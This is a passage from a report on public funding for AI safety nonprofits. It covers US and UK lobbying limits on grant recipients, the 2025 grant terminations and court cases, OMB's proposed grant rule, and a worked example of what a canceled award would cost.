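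The strongest complaint is that much of the cost is fixed. Yale can spread the cost of its grants office and auditors over thousands of awards, while the hypothetical nonprofit has only one or two. Raising the audit threshold to $1 million was a sensible response. Under the old threshold, the nonprofit could have spent only $60,000 in federal money beyond its first award before needing an audit.

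Some of the requirements are worth adopting even without a federal grant. Accurate time records show what a project costs, and having a second person check payments protects donors' money too. A nonprofit that plans to apply within the next year should start both now, because it can't reliably reconstruct a researcher's time months later.

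## Limits on lobbying by grant recipients

Many AI safety nonprofits do research and also try to influence AI laws. A government grant almost never pays for lobbying, but an American charity that takes one can still lobby with its other money, up to a limit in tax law. 501(c)(4) organizations, a type of US nonprofit that can otherwise lobby without such a limit, have to choose between federal grants and federal lobbying.

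### What a US grant cannot pay for

Under the Uniform Guidance, a nonprofit can't charge a federal award for election campaigning or for trying to influence federal or state legislation, according to the eCFR. Trying to influence legislation includes talking to legislators and their staff, urging the public to contact them, and asking a governor to sign or veto a bill. Attending a hearing or analyzing a bill also counts as lobbying if the nonprofit does it to prepare for lobbying.

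The rules make exceptions for several activities that AI safety groups often carry out:

- nonpartisan analysis and research reports;
- discussion of broad social and economic problems;
- technical advice that a legislator has asked for;
- factual testimony or letters on the subject of the grant, in response to a documented request;
- lobbying on a state bill that would directly reduce the cost of the funded project or prevent serious damage to the recipient's authority to carry it out.

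The grant can pay for travel to testify only at a regularly scheduled congressional hearing, and only if the committee's chair or senior minority member has requested the testimony in writing. A researcher who flies to Washington to brief a senator's staff needs donors to pay for the ticket. Costs that qualify for an exception must still be necessary for the project.

The rules on lobbying the executive branch are looser. A recipient can't charge a grant for "improper" influence on an award or regulation, which means influence on any basis other than merit. That rule would allow a charge for a technical comment on NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift.

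A nonprofit also can't recover lobbying costs through its overhead rate. When it negotiates that rate, it must identify those costs separately and certify that it has followed the rules. Employees don't need special time logs for lobbying if it takes up no more than 25% of their paid hours in a month and the nonprofit hasn't seriously misstated its costs in the past five years. A full-time director could lobby one day a week without exceeding that limit, but not two.

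### Lobbying for the grant itself

A separate law, the Byrd Amendment, bars recipients from using federal money to influence officials or members of Congress over the award, renewal or modification of a grant or contract, according to *Presidential Memorandum Focuses on Lobbying by Federal Contractors and Grantees* (Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, 2025). The ban also applies to subawards, so a nonprofit working under a university has to follow it.

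A grant recipient can use its own money to lobby. If it can show it had enough non-federal money to pay for the lobbying, the White House budget office (OMB) assumes it used that money. The hypothetical nonprofit gets most of its income from donors, so it should be able to show this easily.

If the nonprofit hires an outside lobbyist to help it win an award, it must disclose the lobbyist's name, the payments and a short description of the work on Form LLL. Recipients of covered awards also certify that they have complied with the law. Borden, Brown and DeLacy (2025), in *"Byrd" Is the Word for Federal Grantees*, warn that many recipients sign these certifications with little knowledge of what the law requires. A ten-person group is unlikely to hire a lobbyist to win a $600,000 grant, but whoever signs the certification should ask whether a consultant has contacted officials on the group's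 behalf.

### How much a charity can lobby with its own money

American charities, known as 501(c)(3) organizations, can lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of their activities. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has never defined "substantial" exactly. Alliance for Justice's *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2018) reports that most tax practitioners consider 3–5% of a charity's overall activity safe, including work by volunteers. For the hypothetical nonprofit, 3–5% of spending would be $60,000 to $100,000 a year.

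A charity can replace this vague test with a formula by filing the one-page Form 5768, a step called the 501(h) election. Under the formula, given in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* and Political Law Briefing (2026), the share of spending that can go to lobbying falls with each additional $500,000, up to $1.5 million, and is 5% of anything above that. The table assumes that all of the nonprofit's $2 million counts as spending on its charitable purpose.

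| Part of yearly spending | Share allowed | Lobbying allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Fourth $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total: $2,000,000 | 12.5% | $250,000 |

At most a quarter of the $250,000, or $62,500, can go to grassroots lobbying, which means appeals to the public. None of the $250,000 can come from a federal award. Donors may have restricted some of the nonprofit's other funds, and US tax law penalizes private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying, so in practice the lobbying money has to come from general support.

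The formula caps lobbying at $1 million a year, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million. The formula is generous for a small group, and the penalties for a mistake are mild. If the hypothetical nonprofit spent $300,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25% tax on the extra $50,000, or $12,500. According to the IRS, it would lose its tax exemption only if its spending averaged more than 150% of a limit over four years, which is $375,000 a year for all lobbying or $93,750 for grassroots lobbying. Under the vaguer default test, a charity that loses its exemption for excessive lobbying can owe a 5% tax on that year's lobbying costs, and the IRS can charge managers who knowingly approved the spending another 5%.

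A group that lobbies at all should probably make the 501(h) election. The main reason not to would be a very large budget, since the election caps lobbying spending at $1 million a year, a small share of spending for a charity the size of a university.

### What counts as lobbying

For a charity that has made the election, direct lobbying is a communication that takes a position on specific legislation and is addressed to a legislator or an official who helps write legislation. Grassroots lobbying is a communication with the public that takes such a position and encourages people to act on it. Specific legislation includes bills already before a legislature and specific proposals that nobody has introduced yet.

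In *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), AIBS, an association of biologists, asks readers to write to their members of Congress. If the hypothetical nonprofit sent a similar call to action to the public, the staff time would normally count toward its $62,500 limit.

| Activity | Lobbying under 501(h)? | Could a federal research grant pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
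| A balanced study of how AI models behave during tests | No | Yes, if it is part of the project |
| Requested testimony on the funded research | No | Usually |
| A comment on a NIST draft | No | Only if the project needs it |
| Asking a senator to vote for an AI licensing bill | Direct | No |
| Asking the public to call senators about that bill | Grassroots | No |

A study can reach a conclusion about a bill and still count as nonpartisan analysis if it sets out the facts fully and fairly, goes to a wide audience, and doesn't directly urge readers to contact legislators. A group that publishes research on AI risks and recommends mandatory testing in general terms may therefore do very little lobbying in the legal sense. If its researchers send the paper to a legislative committee with a note asking for a vote, that is more likely to count as lobbying.

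### Research charities with an advocacy arm

Some AI safety groups keep research and lobbying in separate organizations, with the advocacy arm usually set up as a 501(c)(4). For example, the Center for AI Safety's sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Under the Simpson Amendment, a 501(c)(4) organization that lobbies is not eligible for a federal "award, grant, or loan" (U.S. Senate, *Exempt Organizations*). The ban applies even if the organization lobbies entirely with private money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on Lobbying Congress with Federal Funds*. Keeping lobbying costs in separate accounts doesn't avoid the ban, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2016). The firm reads the ban as covering federal lobbying, so a 501(c)(4) that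 worked only on state bills might still qualify, but it should get legal advice first.

The research charity can still apply for grants because it is legally separate from the advocacy arm. It needs its own accounts and contracts, and it has to charge the arm for any staff or office space they share. Suppose the charity lends its policy director to the arm one day a week, for which the arm should pay about $40,000 a year. If the charity gave that time for free and the director spent it lobbying, the $40,000 would count toward the charity's own lobbying limit. Charging that amount to a federal grant would be a serious breach of the rules.

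A separate lobbying arm costs money, since it needs a board, a tax return and probably a lawyer. It makes little sense for a group that spends $50,000 a year on lobbying, because a charity can spend that much under the 501(h) limits without one.

### Closer scrutiny of American recipients

On August 28, 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to investigate whether recipients were using federal grants for illegal lobbying. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the attorney general had 180 days, until late February 2026, to report on progress. The Justice Department does not appear to have published any findings.

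The Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Advocacy of federal grantees targeted in new White House memo* argues that the president's memorandum misreads the Byrd Amendment, because federal law doesn't stop grant recipients from lobbying. A member of Congress tried to pass a much broader ban in 1995 and failed. The council is right about the law, but ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Grantee Political Activity and Lobbying Placed Under the Microscope* predicts more scrutiny of recipients that lobby or do politically controversial work.

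OMB has also proposed new limits on what federal awards can pay for. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would exclude three more activities:

- voter registration;
- issue advocacy or public messaging unrelated to the award's objectives;
- attempts to influence a state's executive branch on matters unrelated to the award.

The second of these could affect AI safety groups most. A researcher on an interpretability grant who wrote an op-ed about limits on AI chips would have to do it during hours paid for by donations, even if the op-ed mentioned no bill. Most careful groups would do that anyway. A vaguer part of the proposal would require agencies to avoid "even the appearance" of supporting political activity, according to Akin's *Proposed 2 C.F.R. Part 200 Changes* (2026). An official who took that seriously might prefer an applicant with no public campaigns. The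 stopgap law blocks the rule only through December 11, 2026, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that OMB could finalize it after that.

### The British anti-advocacy clause

AISI says the Alignment Project doesn't pay for lobbying, whether by an outside firm or the recipient's own staff. AISI's wording comes from a dispute over government grants a decade ago.

In February 2016, the British government announced a clause that would have stopped recipients of all new and renewed grants from using the money to influence Parliament, government or political parties. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, had campaigned for such a rule, arguing that the government was paying charities to lobby it. Charities said the clause would silence organizations that knew how policies worked in practice. Scientists worried that it would stop publicly funded researchers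 from reporting their findings to ministers.

The government paused the clause in April, days before it was due to take effect, and replaced it with grant standards in December. The standards exclude "paid for lobbying" but let grants cover giving evidence to parliamentary committees, responding to consultations relevant to the grant, and offering independent policy advice that fits the grant's objectives. For an AI safety group, this is close to the American position. If a project on AI control produces useful evidence, its researchers can use the grant to present it to a committee, but not to campaign for an AI bill.

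British charities can also campaign with other money if the campaign supports their charitable purpose, but they can't support a political party. They have no equivalent of the 501(h) percentages.

### The EU dispute over campaigning groups

In early 2025, center-right members of the European Parliament accused the European Commission of paying environmental groups to lobby for its own climate policies. The dispute was about operating grants, which help pay an organization's general running costs. LIFE, the EU's environment program, gives environmental groups about €15 million ($17 million) a year in these grants.

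On April 1, 2025, the Commission partly conceded the point, saying that some of the work programs attached to these grants had included specific advocacy actions and "undue lobbying activities". The groups had written the programs, and the Commission had accepted them.

Six days later, the European Court of Auditors published a report on EU funding for nongovernmental organizations. The court counted €7.4 billion for work on the EU's internal policies between 2021 and 2023, but warned that it had no reliable overview of the money. It also found that the Commission had not clearly disclosed some of the advocacy it funded. The audit was mainly about transparency, so it gives much more support to the complaint that the public couldn't see what the grants paid for than to the claim that the Commission was running a secret lobbying campaign.

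By then the Commission had changed its approach. In guidance from May 2024, it warned that grant agreements requiring groups to lobby EU institutions could damage the EU's reputation. It later told environmental groups to take such activities out of their LIFE work programs, though they could still lobby with other money.

A Horizon Europe grant is less exposed to this dispute because it pays for defined research. But applicants must explain how their results will be useful, and a policy group might be tempted to promise ten meetings with members of Parliament about the EU AI Act. It would be safer to promise a public report with policy recommendations and pay for any lobbying separately.

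### Whether recipients soften their criticism

A recipient can follow all these rules and still keep quiet because it wants the next grant. This silence is harder to study than lobbying because organizations rarely disclose it.

Most research finds no general drop in advocacy among nonprofits that receive government funding. *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz, 2004) found that American religious congregations and Minneapolis–St. Paul nonprofits with government funding were at least as politically active as those without it. *Fear the Government?* (Lu, 2018) combined the results of many earlier studies and found a weak positive link between government funding and advocacy.

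Larger and more professional nonprofits are better at both winning grants and lobbying, which could hide some self-censorship among grant recipients. These studies also mostly measure how much advocacy an organization does, so a group that replaced a critical report with ten friendly meetings could look more active than before.

Studies of tone and fear are less reassuring. *Silencing Dissent* (Maddison, Denniss and Hamilton, 2004) surveyed Australian nongovernmental organizations and found that most believed groups risked losing their funding if they criticized the government. *Advocacy with Gloves On* (Onyx and colleagues, 2010) found that Australian community organizations continued to advocate but often avoided open confrontation and worked through their relationships with officials. Avoiding confrontation might be good tactics, and the studies can't easily separate tactics from fear.

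Some of the caution about lobbying comes from misunderstanding the law. *A Voice for Nonprofits* (Berry and Arons, 2003) found that many American charities stayed further from politics than the tax rules required, and that charities that had made the 501(h) election were much more active. Briefly explaining the rules to staff could therefore prevent some self-censorship at almost no cost.

None of these studies covers AI safety groups, which are unusual because only a few public agencies fund alignment research. A housing charity that criticizes a national ministry can still apply to its city council, but an AI safety group that reported serious flaws in UK AISI's testing methods would be criticizing one of the few governments likely to fund it.

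A nonprofit that gets 70% of its income from one foundation already has a strong reason not to offend that funder. A government grant that replaces part of that money may make the nonprofit freer to criticize the foundation but more careful about criticizing the government. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which of the two it most needs to criticize. It probably is for a group that does technical research, but taking money from an AI regulator is a bad idea for a group whose main job is to hold that regulator to account.

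### Groups that refuse government money

Outside AI, some watchdogs that investigate governments refuse or restrict government money so that they are free to criticize any government. Human Rights Watch doesn't accept it, directly or indirectly, and Amnesty International doesn't take it for its research and campaigns.

AI safety organizations with a similar published policy are hard to find. The Future of Life Institute reported no identifiable government income in 2024, but that doesn't show that it refuses government money. The field's published funding restrictions mostly concern money from AI companies. METR, one of the strictest groups on company money, has accepted support from UK AISI. Most of these groups study companies' models rather than the conduct of governments, so company money is the more obvious conflict of interest. Few have been offered enough public money to need a policy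 on it.

A nonprofit that wants some protection without refusing all government money could cap it, as FAR.AI caps money from AI developers. FAR.AI's 10% limit would be too strict for the hypothetical nonprofit, because it would allow only $200,000 a year. If the $690,000 federal award replaced donors' money, it would make up about 35% of the nonprofit's income. Before applying, the board should decide whether the group could lose that much and still publish a report the agency disliked. It should also put in writing that funders have no say over what the group publishes.

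## Changes of government, canceled grants and rewritten rules

A US agency can end a research grant partway through even if the recipient has followed every rule. Agencies did this thousands of times in 2025, and the White House has since proposed rules that would make it easier. The government still pays for work done before the cancellation, but losing an award after six months could cost the hypothetical nonprofit more than half its reserve.

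### The terminations of 2025

NSF began ending awards on April 18, 2025, three months after President Trump returned to office. By the summer it had ended more than 1,600, worth roughly $1 billion. NIH employees counted about 2,100 terminated NIH grants, worth around $9.5 billion, in an open letter that June.

NSF said it canceled the awards because they did not match its priorities, particularly those on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and on misinformation. It argued that the government should not pay for misinformation research that someone could use to restrict Americans' speech.

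Some of the canceled work involved AI, such as an award at the Rochester Institute of Technology for a tool to detect photos and videos made with AI. A year later, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2026) still listed "AI-powered social media censorship tools" among its examples of wasteful grants. A nonprofit that studies AI propaganda is therefore at more risk than one that studies interpretability, even if both call their work AI safety.

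The 1,600 canceled awards equal about a fifth of the number NSF made in fiscal year 2025. Most NSF grants last several years, so the share of all active grants that were canceled was much smaller. But any one applicant's risk may differ greatly from that share, because the cuts were concentrated in a few subjects.

The government also cut off grants to particular universities. In the summer of 2025, NSF suspended about 300 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, worth $108 million, after the administration accused the university of tolerating antisemitism. The mathematician Terence Tao was among the researchers who lost funding. About two weeks later, a judge ordered NSF to restore the grants.

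The Los Angeles case should worry AI safety nonprofits, because a university subaward is often their most realistic way to get federal money. A nonprofit could lose that money over a dispute about campus protests, and it would have no part in the negotiations.

### What the award terms allow

To cancel grants, agencies mostly relied on a clause that OMB added to the Uniform Guidance in 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), the clause lets an agency end an award, where the law permits, if the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The clause usually appears in the award terms, so a recipient agrees to it by accepting the grant.

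Many recipients argued that an agency must apply the priorities it had when it made the award, since otherwise a new administration could cancel almost any grant. The government argued that priorities can change. OMB's proposed rule would settle the dispute in the government's favor by referring to priorities "as they exist at the time of the termination". Ropes & Gray reads that wording as a response to the appeals and lawsuits of 2025.

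Grant recipients can object and ask for a hearing when an agency accuses them of breaking the rules, but usually not when it terminates a grant because its priorities have changed. OMB defends this difference by arguing that researchers have little to add about an agency's priorities. It also notes that such a termination doesn't go on the recipient's federal record, so it shouldn't count against a later application.

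Contracts are no safer than grants from cancellation, because the government has long been able to end them for its own convenience. But a contractor can recover the cost of completed work and reasonable expenses of winding down, while the rules for grants leave more of this to the agency's judgment.

### The court cases

In June 2025, Neeta Thakur and other University of California researchers sued over their canceled grants in *Thakur v. Trump*. Judge Rita Lin soon ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore awards to two groups of researchers. The first had received form letters that did not properly explain the decision. The second had lost grants because of their connection to DEI, and Lin thought those cancellations probably violated the researchers' right to free speech. In September she extended the order to other agencies, including NIH and the Defense Department.

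The order protected only University of California researchers. In August 2025, a judge in New York refused to restore NSF's terminated grants for a group of states, and the next month a judge in Washington turned down a request from several scientific and academic associations.

The Supreme Court made lawsuits over canceled grants harder to win on August 21, 2025. In a dispute over about $783 million in NIH grants, the justices voted 5 to 4 to let the terminations stand while the case continued. The majority concluded that federal district courts probably can't order an agency to pay a canceled grant, and that such claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles suits for money against the government. A different majority left in place a ruling against the NIH policies behind the terminations. A recipient might therefore need one lawsuit to challenge a policy and another to get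 its money.

In December 2025, the appeals court in *Thakur* applied the same reasoning. It suspended part of Lin's order for researchers who received form letters, but kept the protection for those with free speech claims. OMB's proposed rule, published in May 2026, also directed recipients who think a termination is unlawful to the Court of Federal Claims.

That court can award money but doesn't normally reinstate grants, and it could decide that a particular grant isn't the kind of contract it has the power to consider. A university with $100 million at stake can afford to sue despite that risk. The hypothetical nonprofit would probably be suing over about $100,000, and its legal bill could easily exceed that.

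### The executive order and the proposed rule

On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. According to Taylor and Zhang (2026) in *FYI science policy news*, the order gives political appointees the final say on grant decisions, including the power to end grants that don't meet agency priorities. It also told OMB to rewrite the Uniform Guidance to match. The order covers discretionary grants, for which an agency chooses the recipients. Almost all research grants are discretionary.

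OMB published its proposal on May 29, 2026. The table shows the parts that would matter most to an AI safety nonprofit.

| Subject | Present rules | Proposed rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing winners | Agencies set their own process, often with expert review | Senior political appointees review every discretionary award |
| Ending an award | It no longer fits program goals or agency priorities | Ending it is in the agency's interest, including for reasons of "national interest" |
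| Pausing an award | Mainly a penalty for breaking the terms | For up to 90 days if a pause is in the agency's interest |
| Foreign partners | Limits vary by agency | No federal money for work with covered countries and entities |
| Publication costs | Generally allowed | Allowed only if a statute requires them or the agency approves them in advance |
| Conference attendance | Generally allowed if the project needs it | Allowed only if the award terms name it |

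**Review by appointees.** Senior appointees would check that each award fits the law, the agency's priorities and the national interest. Where applicable, awards would also have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Outside experts would still score proposals, but appointees could not routinely defer to them. An AI safety group would therefore need to convince both the experts and the appointees, who might know little about the research.

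The agency would have to give a brief reason for ending an award, but not a detailed analysis. It could also suspend an award for 90 days, or longer if the recipient agreed, and then end it. The recipient would have to keep its costs down during the suspension, which is difficult when most of them are salaries.

**Foreign collaboration.** Research awards would normally go only to American organizations. A recipient also could not use federal money, including overhead, for work with covered countries or with entities those countries own or control. The covered countries include those the US has designated as foreign adversaries, such as China. NSF's ban, described earlier, relies on lists of named organizations. Since the Chinese state controls most Chinese universities, OMB's version could cover far more organizations. As under NSF's ban, a nonprofit could still pay for such work with donors'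 money.

A less prominent clause in the proposal would also require a university to make sure that its subrecipients did nothing to "significantly damage the reputation" of the university, the agency or the federal government. If a subrecipient did, the agency could tell the university to end the subaward. Ropes & Gray notes that the proposal gives no example of such damage. This clause could be more dangerous than the one on national interest for a nonprofit that publishes critical evaluations of AI systems the government uses.

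The limits on publication and travel would be easier to comply with. Many AI safety groups already post their papers online for free, and a nonprofit could list the conferences its researchers need to attend in its proposal. The nonprofit would also have to disclose whether anyone working on the application or the project had worked for the funding agency in the previous two years. Such ties would not disqualify the applicant, but they could be common because people in the field move between nonprofits and government institutes.

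A few of the changes would help small applicants. OMB wants agencies to use more multi-year awards and to screen applicants with short statements of interest before asking for full proposals, as the Alignment Project did.

The new terms would apply to awards and amendments that an agency issues after the rule takes effect. A nonprofit with an older award should read any amendment carefully, even one that only extends the deadline, because signing it could make the award subject to the new terms.

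### The arguments for and against the rule

OMB mainly argues that agencies have spent public money on political causes and can't easily stop. It cites a 2024 Senate committee report on a sample of more than 3,000 NSF grants. The report classed over a tenth of them, worth more than $2 billion, as promoting DEI or what it called neo-Marxist views. OMB also argues that circumstances change during a long project, and that elected leaders should be able to move money to something more useful. It considered stricter selection and closer monitoring but decided that neither could replace the power to end an award.

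OMB adds that the government already ends contracts this way and that clear notice lets recipients plan for the risk. But contractors can set aside profits to cover that risk, which grant recipients normally can't do. OMB acknowledges that its rules for termination costs aren't identical to those for contracts, since agencies would decide case by case whether to pay for commitments a recipient makes after the notice.

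House Science Committee Democrats (2026) object that the rule promises transparency while giving agencies "carte blanche" to end grants. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) argues that an appointee who wanted to punish an applicant for its views could write that the project did not advance the president's priorities, and nobody would review the decision. It adds that the administration has already used grants this way and that the rule would make the practice routine.

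27 UNIHTED, a group that campaigns for medical research, objects in *OMB Proposed "Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance" will Permanently Change U.S. Science* that priorities can change from year to year as well as between administrations. It also fears that the foreign limits would stop American scientists from sharing data and building large international studies. AIBS notes that OMB admitted it could not quantify what the changes would cost.

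Some Republicans share these concerns. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, warned that the rule could politicize grants and harm biomedical research, according to Health Policy Watch's *White House Attempt to Control Science Grants is Blocked*.

OMB is right that an agency shouldn't have to fund a useless project for five years, but that argument is weak for the small, short awards an AI safety nonprofit is likely to win. Ending a one-year grant after six months saves the government little money and could force the recipient to lay people off.

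The words "national interest" may matter less than the attention to them suggests. Agencies ended thousands of grants under the existing clause, so their power to cancel is already broad. Review by appointees and suspension of grants when the recipient is not at fault would affect a new applicant more.

### Congress's temporary block

Congress blocked the rule in the stopgap budget it passed in September. Section 157 of the law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), bars OMB from issuing or finalizing the rule, or a substantially similar one, through December 11, 2026. Nonprofit Brief reports that the Senate passed the bill 90 to 6, the House passed it 370 to 48, and President Trump signed it on September 2.

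Those margins exaggerate the opposition to the rule, because the bill also kept the government open. *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill* (Zhang, 2026) reports that House Republicans had rejected two attempts to block the proposal in June. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, tried to block the rule permanently, but her Republican colleagues refused, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

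Stuart Shapiro, a public policy scholar at Rutgers University, told Zhang that OMB staff could still draft the final rule and their response to comments despite the block. Russell Vought, OMB's director, had already moved the rule's planned start from October 1 to January 1.

It was also unclear whether the block covered other agencies' rules. NSF had proposed its own revisions, including termination provisions modeled on OMB's, but reversed course in November after public comments (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). AIBS says NSF removed the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal. NSF can still end grants under the 2020 clause, so recipients face the same risk as before the proposal.

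Other agencies are already writing parts of OMB's rule into their own policies, according to AIBS, which doesn't name the agencies. In November, a coalition of research, nonprofit and government groups asked Congress to step in. Zhang mentions similar revisions at the Education Department, which is not an important funder of AI safety. An applicant to DARPA or NIST should check the terms of the award it is offered, whatever happens to OMB's rule.

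By early December, Congress had barely five business days before the deadline to extend the block, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up*. Another campaign page, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, warned that none of the proposed funding bills included the block, so Congress could keep the government open and still let the block lapse.

Even if the block lapses, the rule probably won't take effect on January 1. Agencies typically publish a rule 30 days before it takes effect, so one published on Monday, December 14 would take effect in mid-January. A nonprofit that signs a federal award before then should get the current terms, unless its agency has already added new ones.

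### Two institutes with new names

Governments can also change what they fund without canceling grants. The UK and the US removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025, which led some researchers to expect less money for AI safety.

The UK made the first change in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

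Its grants changed too, with more money for alignment research despite the new name. The Systemic Safety Grants, its first grant program, offered up to £4 million and opened before the institute dropped "safety" from its name. The Challenge Fund and the £27 million Alignment Project came afterward, and UK AISI and its partners put almost seven times as much into alignment as the first program had offered. Groups that study loss of control therefore had more money to apply for than ever, though a group that studies discrimination by AI systems would have good reason to feel shut out.

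Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used harsher language in June 2025 when he turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, complaining that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In March, NIST had already removed "AI safety" from its agreements with outside partners and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias" in models. CAISI's priorities became cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the capabilities of foreign AI systems.

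Nonprofits lost almost no grant money when the institute was renamed, since it had hardly any to give. The government is also still interested in some of the underlying problems, as AI Forge shows. A nonprofit applying for American grants should describe the technical problem in the words the call for proposals uses. For example, a project on keeping AI agents under control doesn't need "AI safety" in its title.

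### A new British prime minister

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as UK prime minister in 2026. Both are Labour politicians, so this was a much smaller change than the one in Washington. There is no sign that the government canceled any Alignment Project awards as a result.

UK AISI dropped the program's planned second round that year without giving a reason, so it is unclear whether the new leadership was responsible. In October the government promised the institute £120 million, which suggests that it still had political support.

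A change of government can still end British grants, because the government's model grant agreement lets a department end a grant for any reason after a notice period, the length of which is set in the recipient's own agreement. Horizon Europe gives more protection because its standard agreement lists the grounds on which the Commission can end a grant, and a change in political priorities is not among them.

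### When a private donor disappears

Private money can disappear faster than a government grant. The FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed from his cryptocurrency business, opened in February 2022 and promised well over $100 million within months, much of it for work on AI and other catastrophic risks. FTX collapsed in about a week that November. The staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honor many of its commitments.

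Some recipients then had to give money back. FTX's bankruptcy managers tried to recover its past donations for its creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity group that housed 80,000 Hours at the time, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

A donor can also choose to stop funding an area. In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from several, including research on whether digital minds could have moral status. Recipients in those areas had no right to object, just as recipients of government grants have little say when an agency's priorities change.

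| Risk | Government grant | Private donation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical cause | A new administration or changed priorities | Lost wealth or changed interests |
| Work already done | The funder owes allowable costs | Depends on what the donor has already paid |
| Having to return money | If the recipient broke the rules or can't justify costs | Rare, mainly after fraud or bankruptcy |
| Unspent money | The funder usually keeps it | The recipient may already have it in the bank |

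Donors compare better than governments in the last row. If a foundation pays a year's gift in advance and then loses interest, the nonprofit has the rest of the year to look for a replacement, whereas a government that pays monthly can stop almost at once.

The best reason for a nonprofit to have both government grants and private donors is that the two tend to fail for different reasons. A US election doesn't normally wipe out a technology investor's wealth, and NSF doesn't usually cancel signed awards because of a market crash. Two federal grants would give much less protection, since one change of policy could end both.

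### An award that ends after six months

Suppose the hypothetical nonprofit wins a one-year federal award of $690,000, which covers $600,000 of direct costs and overhead at 15%. It hires two researchers on one-year contracts at $100,000 each. The agency ends the award after six months because its priorities have changed.

The nonprofit has earned half of the award, or $345,000, and can still claim any unpaid part of that. Funding the next six months is harder. The table assumes the nonprofit keeps all of its staff, cancels the project's computing and travel without a penalty, and finds no new funding.

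| Cost over the next six months | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Two contract researchers | $100,000 |
| Other staff the award was paying for | $140,000 |
| Shared costs the award would have repaid | $45,000 |
| Total | $285,000 |

Some of the contract researchers' pay may be recoverable. Under the federal rule as it stood in May 2025, copied in CustomsMobile's *Effects of suspension and termination*, an agency doesn't have to cover commitments that a recipient makes after an award ends. It can cover the cost of earlier commitments if the recipient made them properly and not because it expected the termination. An older version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), also requires that the grant would have covered the cost if it had expired normally.

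The recipient must also make every reasonable effort to stop spending. If the researchers' contracts allow one month's notice, the agency will probably refuse to pay for more than that month. If the contracts can't be ended early, the nonprofit has a stronger claim to the full six months, but the agency could ask why the nonprofit signed them on those terms. The other staff are permanent employees, so the nonprofit should assume it will have to pay them itself.

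The possible outcomes, with overhead at 15% on whatever the agency accepts, are roughly:

| Outcome | Agency repays | Reserve pays | Reserve left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both researchers stay; agency accepts six months' pay | $115,000 | $170,000 | $330,000 |
| Both leave after a month; agency accepts that month | $19,000 | $183,000 | $317,000 |
| Both stay; agency accepts one month's pay | $19,000 | $266,000 | $234,000 |
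| Both stay; agency accepts nothing | $0 | $285,000 | $215,000 |

The nonprofit survives in every case, but it could run short of cash well before any repayment arrives. If the agency was also two months behind on earlier claims, it would owe the nonprofit another $115,000. In the worst case, the nonprofit would have $100,000 available at the end of the year, enough for about two and a half weeks of normal spending.

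A suspension could do similar damage less visibly. If OMB's rule took effect and the agency paused the award for 90 days, the same staff and shared costs would come to $142,500. The nonprofit would have to find that money without knowing whether to keep the team or lay people off.

A private donor's collapse could be worse. Suppose a donor had paid $345,000 of a $690,000 gift before going bankrupt, and its creditors then recovered everything it had paid. The nonprofit would face the same $285,000 in costs and would also have to return the $345,000, for a total of $630,000, which is more than its whole reserve.

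The nonprofit can limit the loss before it signs the award. Contracts with a one-month notice period would reduce the amount at risk, although good researchers may want more security. A better option is to ask a donor to promise to cover the two researchers' remaining pay if the government cancels. That would cost the donor at most $100,000, and nothing if the grant ran its full term.
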